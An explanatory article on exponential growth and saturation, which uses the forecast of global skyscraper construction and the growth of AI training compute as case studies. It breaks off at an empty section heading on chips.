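# Exponential trends in AI compute, model size and capability, and whether they saturate

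## Exponential trends, logarithmic scales and saturation

Several quantities used to track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) have grown exponentially, meaning by a roughly constant factor each year. The computing that developers use to train leading models has grown this way since at least 2020. Model size also did so for a time, and the length of the tasks that models can finish has done so by some measures. Exponential growth forms a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes the trend easy to extend.

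Forecasters have extrapolated exponential trends in many fields besides AI. In *Forecasting the Urban Skyline with Extreme Value Theory*, Auerbach and Wan (2018) extrapolated the 8% yearly growth of skyscraper construction since 1950 to project 41,000 towers by 2050. The question in all such cases is how long the real quantity will follow the trend. It is generally agreed that it will eventually depart from it. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts that every process eventually meets physical or practical limits, and objects only that this doesn't tell us when.

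### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity y grows exponentially when

y = a · exp(bt)

where a is its size at the start, t is time in years and b is the growth rate. Each year multiplies y by the same factor, exp(b), however large y has already become. Taking the logarithm of both sides gives log y = log a + bt (in natural logarithms), which is the equation of a straight line with slope b. The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and grows fivefold a year.

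| Year | Size | Gain over the year | Logarithm of size (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0.00 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 25 | 20 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 125 | 100 | 2.10 |
| 4 | 625 | 500 | 2.80 |

The gains get larger each year, but the logarithm rises by the same 0.70 every time. On a logarithmic axis, each point's height is its logarithm, so the five points lie on a straight line. Statisticians call this a log-linear trend, which is another name for exponential growth. This rate is often described as 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, where one order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

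A more intuitive way to state it is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. It equals ln 2 divided by ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor. For 8% a year, g is 1.08 and the doubling time is 0.693/0.077, or about nine years. For fivefold growth it is 0.693/1.609, which is 0.43 of a year, or 5.2 months. (The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage works for 8% and fails badly for 400%.)

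Small differences in the slope lead to large differences in long-range forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Five more years of growth would multiply today's figure by about 1,000 at the fourfold rate and by almost 7,800 at the sixfold rate. A forecast could therefore be wrong by a wide margin even if the line stays straight.

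### Curves that start out looking exponential

The usual picture of growth that runs out is the logistic curve, also called an S-curve or sigmoid:

y = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

K is the ceiling at which the curve flattens. The inflection point t0 is when y reaches half of K; yearly gains grow until then and shrink afterwards. Long before t0, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so the curve is nearly indistinguishable from exponential growth at rate r. The relative growth rate at any moment is r(1 − y/K), which is 1% below r when y is 1% of K, 10% below when y is 10% of K, and half of r at the inflection point.

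Epidemics are the classic case of exponential growth that saturates. Each patient infects others, so cases multiply at first, but growth slows as fewer people remain who have not yet had the virus.

Suppose the quantity in the table had a ceiling of 1,000. Starting from the same 1, with the same early growth rate, it would reach 5.0, 24.4, 111 and 385 in years one to four, where the exponential reaches 5, 25, 125 and 625. In year two the gap is about 2%, less than the error in most real measurements. By year six the logistic curve stands at 940 and the exponential at 15,625. This is why a ceiling is so hard to estimate from early data, a difficulty that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its own measurements. (METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.)

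On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve loses its S shape and looks like a straight line that gradually bends until it is horizontal.

Growth can also be superexponential, meaning that the doubling time gets shorter and the curve on a logarithmic chart steepens. The simplest example is hyperbolic growth, y = C/(ts − t), where C is a constant and y approaches infinity as t approaches the date ts. Starting 100 years before that date, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

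World population followed a similar pattern. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output both grew faster than exponentially for most of known history, on a path that would reach infinity around 2052, plus or minus ten years. Population's growth rate had already peaked around 1970, about 80 years before that date. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) attributes the timing to the characteristic growth time, which had shrunk from 2,800 years to 64. Population can hardly keep accelerating once that time is comparable to a human life. Growth that is faster than exponential can therefore still slow down, and the formula that fitted past population could not show when this would happen without a separate fact about human lifespan.

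### How long a trend should last

The population case suggests that the best way to decide how far to extend a line is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, how quickly patients recover and how many people are susceptible can estimate roughly where the epidemic will level off. AI forecasters know what data centers cost and how long they take to build, but they know much less about why more computing yields more capable models or whether it will continue to do so.

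*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law as the default for processes that nobody understands. The law predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In its simplest form, the chance that a trend T years old ends within the next t years is t/(T + t). If the era of scaling up AI began in 2019 and is seven years old, it has a 50% chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance (2/9) of ending within two.

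The 22% figure is less reliable than its two digits suggest. The essay acknowledges that starting in 2019 is somewhat arbitrary, and starting two years earlier lowers the figure to 18%. The rule also assumes that the observer encounters the trend at a random point in its duration, but people tend to notice an exponential once it has grown large, which may well be late. The rule is mainly useful as a check on false confidence, because anyone who predicts that the trend will bend next year, or in thirty years, needs a reason.

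### Four meanings of saturation

The meaning of "ends" in that rule is also unclear. People say a trend has "saturated" to describe at least four different situations, and a forecast that holds in one can fail in another.

The simplest case of saturation is a level that stops rising. The airspeed record climbed through several generations of engines, each taking over as the previous one neared its limits, and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. It stopped partly because of physics and partly because no one had enough economic or political reason to pay for the next technology.

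Growth in tall buildings is easier to misread, because the stock (all towers standing) can keep rising while the flow (towers completed each year) stays flat. In 2017, builders completed 144 towers of 200 meters or more, which raised the world's stock by 12.3% to 1,319, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *2017 Sets Records for Geographical Diversity, Number, and Height of Skyscrapers*. For 2026, the Council on Vertical Urbanism, the industry body that keeps the count, forecasts about 140 completions, on top of a stock that had passed 2,580 by the end of 2025 (CVU, 2026). The forecast flow is about the same as in 2017, although the stock has nearly doubled since then. The stock is still growing, but 140 more towers would raise it by only 5.4%.

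A trend can also slow from one exponential rate to a lower one without flattening, which appears on a logarithmic chart as a kink between two straight segments. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026, found such a kink in the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. It grew about sixfold a year during the surge of 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Over three years, the old rate would multiply quarterly sales by 216 and the new one by about 16, so a forecast based on the 2023 rate would be too high by a factor of more than ten, even if growth never levelled off. Epoch AI also sees some signs of further slowing since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

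Finally, scores may level off because of the test's limits, even if models are still improving. A test can no longer tell stronger models apart once they all solve nearly everything in it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a test as saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test seems to permit. If the scores cluster well below that maximum, the paper calls it stagnation, which a new kind of model may still end.

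To measure the bunching, Akhtar and colleagues divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. They call the result R and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). A gap twice the expected error gives an index of 0.02, and a gap half the expected error gives 0.78. Of 60 widely used language tests, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher. One weakness is that the index uses the best score anyone has reached as a stand-in for the ceiling, so a high value can come from stagnation as well as from saturation. They say the two are often hard to separate in practice.

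METR's work is the clearest example of a test reaching its limit before the trend did. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (in hours of a human expert's work) at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* described its newly enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a notice to its time-horizon chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A reader could have mistaken 16 hours for a limit of the models rather than of the tasks.

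METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added tasks that would take people far longer. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the same update, models were weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding, so exponential improvement on one set of tasks does not show how fast models improve at everything else.

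### Compute, size and capability

"AI progress" on a logarithmic chart can refer to any of three trends. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). xAI's Grok 4 took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest training run known to Epoch AI as of mid-2026. Training compute for the leading models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. "Compute" also often refers to the chips themselves or their speed, and chip sales can grow at a quite different rate from the size of the largest training run.

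Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and a model's size is how many parameters it has. A developer can increase training compute without adding parameters by training the same model on more data.

Capability, meaning what a model can do, has no natural unit, so researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which test different models on the same fixed set of tasks. The choice of scale affects the shape of the curve. A percentage score cannot pass 100, so it must flatten even if the models keep improving. A time horizon in hours has no upper limit and can grow exponentially, as long as the testers can supply longer tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, rises in a straight line on a linear axis. It has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) appeared in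 September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The index has no meaningful doubling time because its zero point is set by convention.

The three trends influence one another, but they need not level off at the same time. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that earlier gains came largely from bigger models, more data and more computing during initial training. Since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from further training after that stage and from extra computing while a model works on an answer. Capability could therefore keep rising steeply after parameter counts level off, so a plateau in parameters alone would not show that capability had stopped improving.

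## Skyscraper construction since 1950: a log-linear forecast and its outcome

Auerbach and Wan's log-linear skyscraper forecast is unusual because they published its exact method and the same kind of data kept arriving for years afterwards. Their data came from the Council on Vertical Urbanism (CVU), then called the Council on Tall Buildings and Urban Habitat (CTBUH). Since 2017, yearly completions have stopped growing, but the total number of towers has grown at about the forecast rate.

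### The model and its holdout test

Auerbach and Wan counted buildings above 150 meters and 40 floors, a threshold roughly the size of the United Nations Headquarters in New York. At the end of 2017, the Council's database held 3,251 of them in 258 cities. They avoided a lower threshold because the Council relies on its members and the public to report buildings, who miss some of the smaller ones. Their fit starts in 1950 and so excludes the hiatus between the Great Depression and the Second World War, which they assumed to be an anomaly.

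Let N_t be the number of towers that builders complete in year t. The model treats each N_t as an independent draw from a Poisson distribution with mean

E[N_t] = exp(α + βt)

The Poisson distribution describes counts of events that each have a small chance of happening, independently of one another. One can picture many building plots, each with a small chance of getting a tall tower in a given year. The model is a log-linear trend with random scatter, where α sets the level of the curve and β its growth rate. Auerbach and Wan chose the α and β that make the observed counts most probable, which gave the 8% growth rate.

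Extending the curve gives about 38,000 new towers between 2018 and 2050, or 41,000 in total, with a standard error of 7,000. At 8% annual growth, this requires the curve to rise from about 240 completions a year in 2017 to about 3,000 a year in 2050, or one every three hours. The standard error reflects how precisely the past counts determine the curve. It doesn't include the chance that growth stops being exponential, which is the main uncertainty.

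In a holdout test over an equally long horizon, Auerbach and Wan refitted the model to data up to 1984 and predicted the next 33 years. The refitted model predicted that 3,082 towers would be completed from 1950 to the end of 2017, 3% more than the actual 2,988. This is the best argument for the forecast, but it is only one test, and it measures error in a running total, where years above the trend offset years below it. The yearly errors also came in streaks, most noticeably in the late 1990s, when construction departed from the trend. The years are therefore not fully independent, and a run of bad years is more likely than the model implies.

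The choice of 1950 as the starting year also matters. Ahlfeldt and Barr (2020), in *The Economics of Skyscrapers*, fitted a similar line to 120 years of completions above 150 meters, including the hiatus, and found growth of 4.9% a year. At that rate, starting from the same 240 completions a year, there would be about 23,000 towers by 2050. The difference of 18,000 is more than twice the published standard error.

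### Why record heights rise

The world's tallest building has doubled in height since 1950. Auerbach and Wan found little sign that builders had learned to make the typical very tall tower taller. Among buildings above 225 meters, the median height rose by less than half a meter a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from no rise. They concluded that records rise because there are more towers. Each new tower is another draw from the same distribution of heights, and more draws tend to produce a higher maximum, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village.

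To estimate how high the maximum might go, they used the generalized Pareto distribution, a standard formula for values beyond a high threshold. If a tower is already taller than a threshold u, the chance that it is taller than x is

P(X > x | X > u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale in meters and ξ sets how slowly the chance falls as x increases. They estimated ξ at about 0.2, which makes the tail heavy. Far above the threshold, doubling the excess height divides the chance by about 2⁵, or 32. A thin-tailed distribution would make such buildings far rarer.

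They then drew a random height for each of the roughly 8,400 new towers above 225 meters that the first model implies by 2050, noted the tallest, and repeated this a thousand times. The tallest exceeded 1,000 meters in 77% of the runs and one mile (1,609 meters) in 9%. With data from before 1984, the same procedure gave a median record of 924 meters for 2017. The actual record was 828 meters, the height of the Burj Khalifa in Dubai.

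The conclusion about typical heights is less secure than the fit suggests. If better technology made every building 10% taller, more of them would cross the 225-meter line, but most of those would be only just above it, which would hold the median down. With a pure power-law tail, the distribution of heights above the line wouldn't change at all. Ahlfeldt and Barr estimate that the cost of height fell by about 2% a year in the long run, which should have made buildings taller. The growth in the number of towers above 225 meters may therefore partly reflect buildings getting taller.

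However, the claim that typical heights would stay about the same has held up well as a forecast. The *CTBUH Year in Review* (2023) reported that the average height of completed buildings over 200 meters had stayed between 236.5 and 257.1 meters. Elevator World's *CTBUH 2025 Trends & Forecasts* gave the 2024 average as 230.4 meters.

### Completions since 2017

The forecast of the number of skyscrapers is harder to test, because the Council's annual reviews cover only buildings of at least 200 meters, for which its records are more complete. The closest match to the 150-meter threshold is a table by country in the Council's online database, The Skyscraper Center, whose rows added up to about 7,750 buildings in May 2026. That is more than the roughly 6,000 that growth of 8% a year from 3,251 would have given by the end of 2025, but the table includes buildings with fewer than 40 floors, and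 a running total doesn't show how many towers opened each year. The 200-meter series is therefore a stand-in, and it may exaggerate a slowdown because limits on height and on large loans probably affect the tallest projects most.

| Year | Early count, 200 m and over | Later count | 8% growth from 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 144 | 150 | 144 |
| 2018 | – | 163 | 156 |
| 2019 | 126 | 148 | 168 |
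| 2020 | 106 | 122 | 181 |
| 2021 | – | 118 | 196 |
| 2022 | 147 | 155 | 212 |
| 2023 | 175 | 184 | 229 |
| 2024 | 123 | 130 | 247 |
| 2025 | 141 | – | 267 |
| 2026 | about 140 (forecast) | – | 288 |

The early counts come from articles about the annual reviews: BD+C's *2019 sets new record for supertall building completion* (2019), Dezeen's *Dramatic drop in skyscrapers built in 2020 as coronavirus impacts global construction*, and Elevator World's *CTBUH Releases 2023 Report on Tall Trends* (2024). The 2025 figure is from Turner & Townsend's *The world is getting taller*, and the 2026 forecast is from CVU.

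The Council keeps finding towers it had missed. Its 2019 count rose from 126 to 133 and then to 148, a 17% increase. Its 2022 count rose from 147 to 151 in the *CTBUH Data Handbook* (Kim, Miranda and colleagues, 2023) and then to 155 in Elevator World's *Year in Review*. The 2024 count had risen from 123 to 130 by March 2025 (ASCE, 2025). If the 2025 count of 141 also rises by 17%, it will reach about 165, still 38% below the 267 that 8% growth would have produced.

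However, starting the comparison at 144 makes the forecast look less accurate, because 2017 came late in a boom. By the Council's revised counts, builders completed 32 towers in 2007 and 150 in 2017, growth of about 17% a year. If completions had always grown at 8%, a stock of 1,319 towers would correspond to only about 98 completions a year. An 8% trend line that starts at 98 in 2017 reaches 181 in 2025. Completions in 2025 were 22% below that line, compared with 47% below the line that starts at 144, and they were above the lower line as recently as 2023. Completions have been roughly flat since 2017, but they have been far below every reasonable version of the 8% trend only in the last two years.

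The industry didn't predict this either. In August 2023, Kim and colleagues wrote that the trajectory pointed to "sustained long-term growth". In January 2024, CTBUH's *Report Reveals Upward Momentum in Tall Building Construction Globally* (2024) described the record year of 2023 as a return to pre-pandemic conditions. The Council expected 150 to 190 completions in 2024, and was wrong even though it had a list of the towers under construction and was forecasting less than a year ahead.

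### The stock kept growing

The number of towers standing, taken alone, suggests that the forecast is holding. It grew from 1,319 at the end of 2017 to 2,583 at the end of 2025, an average of 8.8% a year. Part of this rise comes from record-keeping rather than new construction. Subtracting the towers added from 2018 to 2022 from the Council's total for 2022 gives about 1,370 at the end of 2017, which lowers the average to about 8.2% a year, still slightly above the predicted rate.

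The average is so high because it combines fast early growth with slower recent growth. By 2025 the stock's yearly growth had slowed from 12.3% to 5.8%, and if completions stay flat, that rate will halve again each time the stock doubles. Completions have fallen 23% from their 2023 peak, from 184 to 141, though Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, describes them as "slightly down".

If completions stay flat at 140 a year, there would be about 6,100 towers over 200 meters in 2050, compared with about 16,700 under steady 8% growth from 2017. If towers between 150 and 200 meters follow the same path, the total over 150 meters would be about 15,000 instead of the 41,000 the paper forecast.

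The height forecast also changes, because it depends on how many towers are built. With about 31% as many new towers, the chance of a building above 1,000 meters by 2050 falls from 77% to about 37%, and the chance of a mile-high one falls from 9% to about 3%. These figures don't account for particular projects. Whether a building passes 1,000 meters soon depends more on the Jeddah Tower in Saudi Arabia than on these statistics. Auerbach and Wan expected the tower, planned at 1,000 meters, to open in 2020, and workers have resumed building it.

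### Why completions stopped growing

The pandemic contributed to the decline by delaying projects, but the Council wrote that Covid-19 was "not the only cause". Dezeen reported in 2020 that the Council had confirmed effects on at least nine projects due that year and assumed there were many more. Completions had already fallen in 2019, by 13.7% on the first count, which BD+C published that December. Delays also moved some completions into later years. Merdeka 118 in Kuala Lumpur and the Wuhan Greenland Center both slipped from 2022 to 2023 and helped to make 2023 a record. Averaging 2020 to 2023 evens out most of these shifts and gives 145 completions a year, almost the same as the 144 first reported for 2017.

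Chinese policy is part of the explanation. The *CTBUH Year in Review* refers to "strict capping of tall projects in China" and notes that no developer anywhere had begun a tower over 500 meters in the previous year. It expects most new towers to be between 200 and 400 meters. A cap mainly removes the tallest projects, so it explains the lack of very tall towers better than it explains the flat count of all towers above 200 meters.

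Finance probably matters more for the count. In early 2025 developers had 260 projects over 200 meters on hold worldwide, 190 of them in China. Elevator World reports that lenders there had cut back and large developers had run into trouble. A year later the figures were almost the same, 259 and 193. One long-delayed project is the Tianjin 117 tower, also known as Goldin Finance 117, which The Skyscraper Center's report on 2017 put at the top of its list of completions expected for 2018. The tower is still unfinished 18 years after construction began, and the elevator company Otis expects completion by the end of 2027, according to Kim (2026), in *The world's tallest unoccupied skyscraper has set another record*.

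The average construction time for towers also rose, from 4.3 years in 2010 to 5.8 years in 2022, for reasons the Council hasn't determined. While construction times are rising, fewer towers finish each year than start, even if the number of starts stays steady. A rise of 1.5 years over 12 years lowers annual completions by about 12%. This effect ends once construction times stop rising, so it can explain some of the shortfall but not a permanent ceiling.

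The shift to working from home is a weaker explanation, at least so far. Buildings used only as offices made up 50% of completions in 2022, up from 38% in 2018. But developers had committed to most of those towers before the pandemic, so any fall in demand for offices would only now appear in the counts.

### Whether cities are independent

The Poisson model assumes that tower projects are independent. Auerbach and Wan concede that projects in the same city at the same time are not. But they argue, mostly from earlier studies by the economist Jason Barr, that conditions are largely independent across cities and periods, and they note that no city has more than a tenth of the world's skyscrapers.

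Counting by city overstates the diversity of skyscraper construction. China has 3,645 of the roughly 7,750 buildings over 150 meters, or 47%. It accounted for 65% of completions over 200 meters in 2016 and for over 60% in 2024, according to CTBUH (2025). Developers in Shenzhen and Wuhan face the same national rules and credit conditions. Ahlfeldt and Barr also find that national economic growth has become a much stronger predictor of skyscraper construction. In the 1970s, 1% more growth over a decade was associated with about 0.5% more completions in a country, compared with about 5% more by the 2010s.

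In a Poisson model with a constant mean, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. The latest counts for 2018 to 2025 average 145, but their variance is about 490, more than three times as large, which suggests that common factors affect many projects at once.

China accounts for the 2019 decline but not for all of the 2024 one. Chinese completions fell from 92 in 2018 to 57 in 2019, a larger drop than the fall in the world total, so completions elsewhere must have grown. In 2024 China completed over 60% of the world's 123 towers, or at least 74, compared with 96 of the 179 that CTBUH (2024) listed for 2023. The rest of the world therefore fell from 83 to at most 49, a steeper decline than China's. CTBUH blamed rising interest rates, tighter financing and supply chains, which affect developers in many countries at once. So completions were not independent between countries, just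 as they were not independent within one.

Auerbach and Wan suggested adding country and regional effects to a future version of the model. This would have made the uncertainty estimate more realistic, but it wouldn't have predicted the slowdown. They also listed a global upheaval and a change in how people work as things that could break the trend, and MIT Technology Review named disease in its article on the paper. The range around the forecast of 41,000 was not widened to account for any of these risks.

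### Plateau or pause

Completions have plateaued for now, and the plateau will probably last until about 2030. A tower started today that takes 5.8 years to build will open in 2032, so most of the towers that will open in the next few years are already under construction. By the Council's count, the number of buildings over 200 meters under construction or topped out (at full height but unfinished) fell from 472 in early 2025 to just under 400 a year later.

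Even keeping up the present rate may be difficult. To finish 140 towers a year when each takes 5.8 years, builders need about 810 in progress. The 400 active projects and the 259 on hold total only about 660. This shortfall makes a quick return to 8% growth unlikely, but it doesn't prove that a decline is coming, because the Council may well be missing some recent starts, as it has missed completions.

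An earlier eight-year spell of flat or falling completions ended in rapid growth, which gives some support for calling it a pause. Completions over 200 meters fell from 19 in 1992 to one in 1995 and didn't pass 19 again until 2000, after which the boom began. These numbers are small, so a few projects could account for much of the swing.

Clearing the backlog of 259 stalled projects could easily be mistaken for a recovery. If developers finished them all over five years, they would add about 50 completions a year and push the annual count to around 190, a new record. A better sign that the slowdown is a pause would be a rise in new construction starts, followed about six years later by completions that stay above 184 for several years. If starts stay low and completions drift back to 140 or less after the backlog clears, construction has plateaued.

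The 2050 forecast could still be approximately right despite a pause in growth. If growth of 8% a year resumed in 2026, the total would reach about 34,000 by 2050, roughly one standard error below the paper's forecast of 41,000. If completions stayed flat until 2050, the total would be about 15,000, nearly four standard errors below the forecast. Reaching 41,000 would now take growth of about 9.5% a year for 25 years.

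It would probably also take another country building on China's scale. Growth since 1950 has moved from region to region, with the oil-rich Middle East building heavily in the 1980s and the Pacific Rim in the 2000s. India is the only other country with a comparable population. Mumbai completed 32 towers over 200 meters between 2020 and 2024, but India has 138 buildings over 150 meters, less than 4% of China's total.

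## Training compute: its growth and the limits on it

The computing used in the largest AI training runs has grown fivefold every year since 2020. Skyscraper construction, growing at 8% a year, takes 21 years to grow that much. Growth as fast as AI's reaches the limits of budgets, factories and power grids within years, so forecasters can estimate at least roughly when it will happen.

### Estimating training compute

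Developers often keep the size of their training runs to themselves, so outsiders have to estimate it. One method counts operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Correcting the parameters takes a further pass backwards through the calculation, which costs about twice as much. Total training compute C is therefore roughly

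C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 3.15×10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists it at 3×10²³.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × peak speed × training time × utilization

Vladimir Nesov estimates in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) that GPT-4 was trained on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 3×10¹⁴ operations per second. At 40% utilization, meaning that they reach 40% of their peak speed in practice, the chips would perform 2.6×10²⁵ operations in three and a half months. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2×10²⁵ operations.

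The two methods often agree well when both can be used. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* applies them to AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that made deep learning popular. AlexNet trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. Counting operations gives 4.7×10¹⁷ FLOP, and the hardware method gives 5.0×10¹⁷. For most models, OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value. On a trend line that rises fivefold a year, an error of that size moves a point by five to eight months, which matters a lot for a claim about one model but much less for a slope fitted to a decade of models.

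### The measured trend

OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the training compute of prominent models had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than tenfold a year. In the half-century before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

The faster trend didn't last. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended OpenAI's line to the release of GPT-3, where it implied a model with more than five times GPT-3's compute. The line was so steep partly because it ended at AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used most of its compute to simulate games. Epoch AI found that including AlphaGo Zero and a related system is alone enough to make growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards.

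In a 2024 analysis that used three times as many compute estimates as its previous one, Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For frontier models, those in the top ten by compute when they were released, it grew 5.3-fold a year.

Epoch AI also tested whether a simple exponential described the data better than three alternatives: an exponential with a kink, one with a sudden jump, and hyperbolic growth. More flexible curves always fit past data better, so Epoch AI scored them with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. Lower scores are better. For notable models overall, none of the alternatives was reliably better than the simple exponential. For frontier models without the two Go systems, the simple exponential scored 222, the kinked one 201 and the hyperbolic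 curve 262. The kinked curve also had the lowest score in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data.

Growth in training compute slowed around 2018 and has been about 4.2-fold a year since. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly until training runs reached around 10²² FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Training compute for the largest language models grew about tenfold a year while they caught up with the rest of the field, then about fivefold a year from mid-2020.

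To check the rate, Epoch AI started from GPT-3 and projected the growth forward to later models. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, fourfold annual growth predicts 1×10²⁵ FLOP and fivefold growth predicts 3×10²⁵. GPT-4's estimated compute, 2×10²⁵ FLOP, lies between them. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the data used to calculate the 4–5× rate included GPT-4. A fairer test uses only models from before GPT-3, whose training compute had grown between 3.2-fold and 6.9-fold a year, depending on whether the sample includes all notable models or only frontier ones. Those rates predict between 8×10²⁴ and 7×10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4. That range includes the estimate, but its top is more than eight times its bottom. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time would have predicted about 3×10²⁶ FLOP, about 14 times the estimate.

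Two more years of data show similar growth. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which implies 4.3-fold growth a year since GPT-3. Epoch AI's dashboard for November 2026 still gives fivefold annual growth since 2020. However, Epoch AI had acknowledged in May that it had limited data on closed models after early 2025, and Grok 4 was still the largest run it knew of a year after its release. If nobody had trained a larger model by then, growth since GPT-3 would have averaged only 3.4-fold a year. More likely, some developers have trained larger models without disclosing the figures. Enough hardware exists to do so, since by the formula above, the largest known data center, with the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, could complete a run ten times the size of Grok 4's in three and a half months.

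### What the growth consists of

The hardware formula also shows where the growth comes from. For the largest models since 2018, Epoch AI found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Because the factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is proportional to the logarithm of its growth rate. More chips account for about 40%, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for most of the rest. Utilization may also have improved, by about 1.1-fold a year, but only 22 models had usable utilization figures.

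(The three factors multiply to 3.6, a little less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because many models lack one or more of the figures. For models with all three, the product is 4.3.)

The number of chips used per training run has grown in jumps. Google trained a system on 800 chips in 2016, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 16,384 in 2024, according to Rahman in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. Also in 2024, according to Nesov, xAI trained Grok 3 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on about 100,000 H100 chips each. That is four times as many chips as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 two years earlier, and each chip was more than three times as fast.

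The same growth can also be split into spending and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI's dashboard shows the first rising 3.5-fold a year and the second 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2-fold annual growth in compute. By this measure, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth. Better chips alone would have doubled compute every 1.7 years, close to the pace before 2012.

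### Run length

Training runs can't keep getting longer, because a long run commits the developer to old chips and old methods. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. A run that lasts L years has to start L years before then, when chips and algorithms were worse by a factor of exp(−gL), where g is the rate at which they improve. The value of the run is therefore proportional to

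L · exp(−gL)

which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar 1.35-fold. That makes g equal to ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.4, and the best length 8.6 months. The uncertainty in both rates widens this to between 6 and 14 months. Faster progress lowers the limit. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, which is the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months.

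Since 2020, the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year, a little slower than it has since 2018. At the post-2020 rate, runs will reach the limit around May 2027. The 90% interval is from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached the limit already.

When this factor stops growing, total growth falls from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold (5/1.4), and the doubling time rises from 5.2 months to 6.5. After three years, the largest run would be 46 times its starting size instead of 125 times.

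Developers could make up the difference with more chips, but the number of chips per run would have to grow 2.4-fold a year instead of 1.7-fold. They could build clusters faster or split a run across several sites. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were trained in the second way. Either approach costs more up front than training for longer, because the developer has to obtain more chips instead of continuing to use the ones it already has.

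### Lead times

Larger investments also take longer to carry out. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the delay between planning a project and using it varies with the amount a single lab spends.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 0.5 |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 |
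| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. Epoch AI argues that this slows growth because investors won't commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once. They wait to see what one stage earns before funding the next, so longer lead times mean fewer stages per decade. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, a lab would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until about 2035.

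There is little sign of this slowdown so far. By November 2026, OpenAI's compute spending was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Investors have evidently been willing to fund the next stage before the last one has paid off. Construction has also been quick. xAI completed its first Colossus data center in 122 days, though a one-gigawatt (GW) site still takes about two years. The slowdown could still come at a larger scale, since no lab has reached the $300 billion level at which it would need new chip factories. Epoch AI itself acknowledged that the effect might be half as large as its best guess.

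### Chips and the labs' share of them

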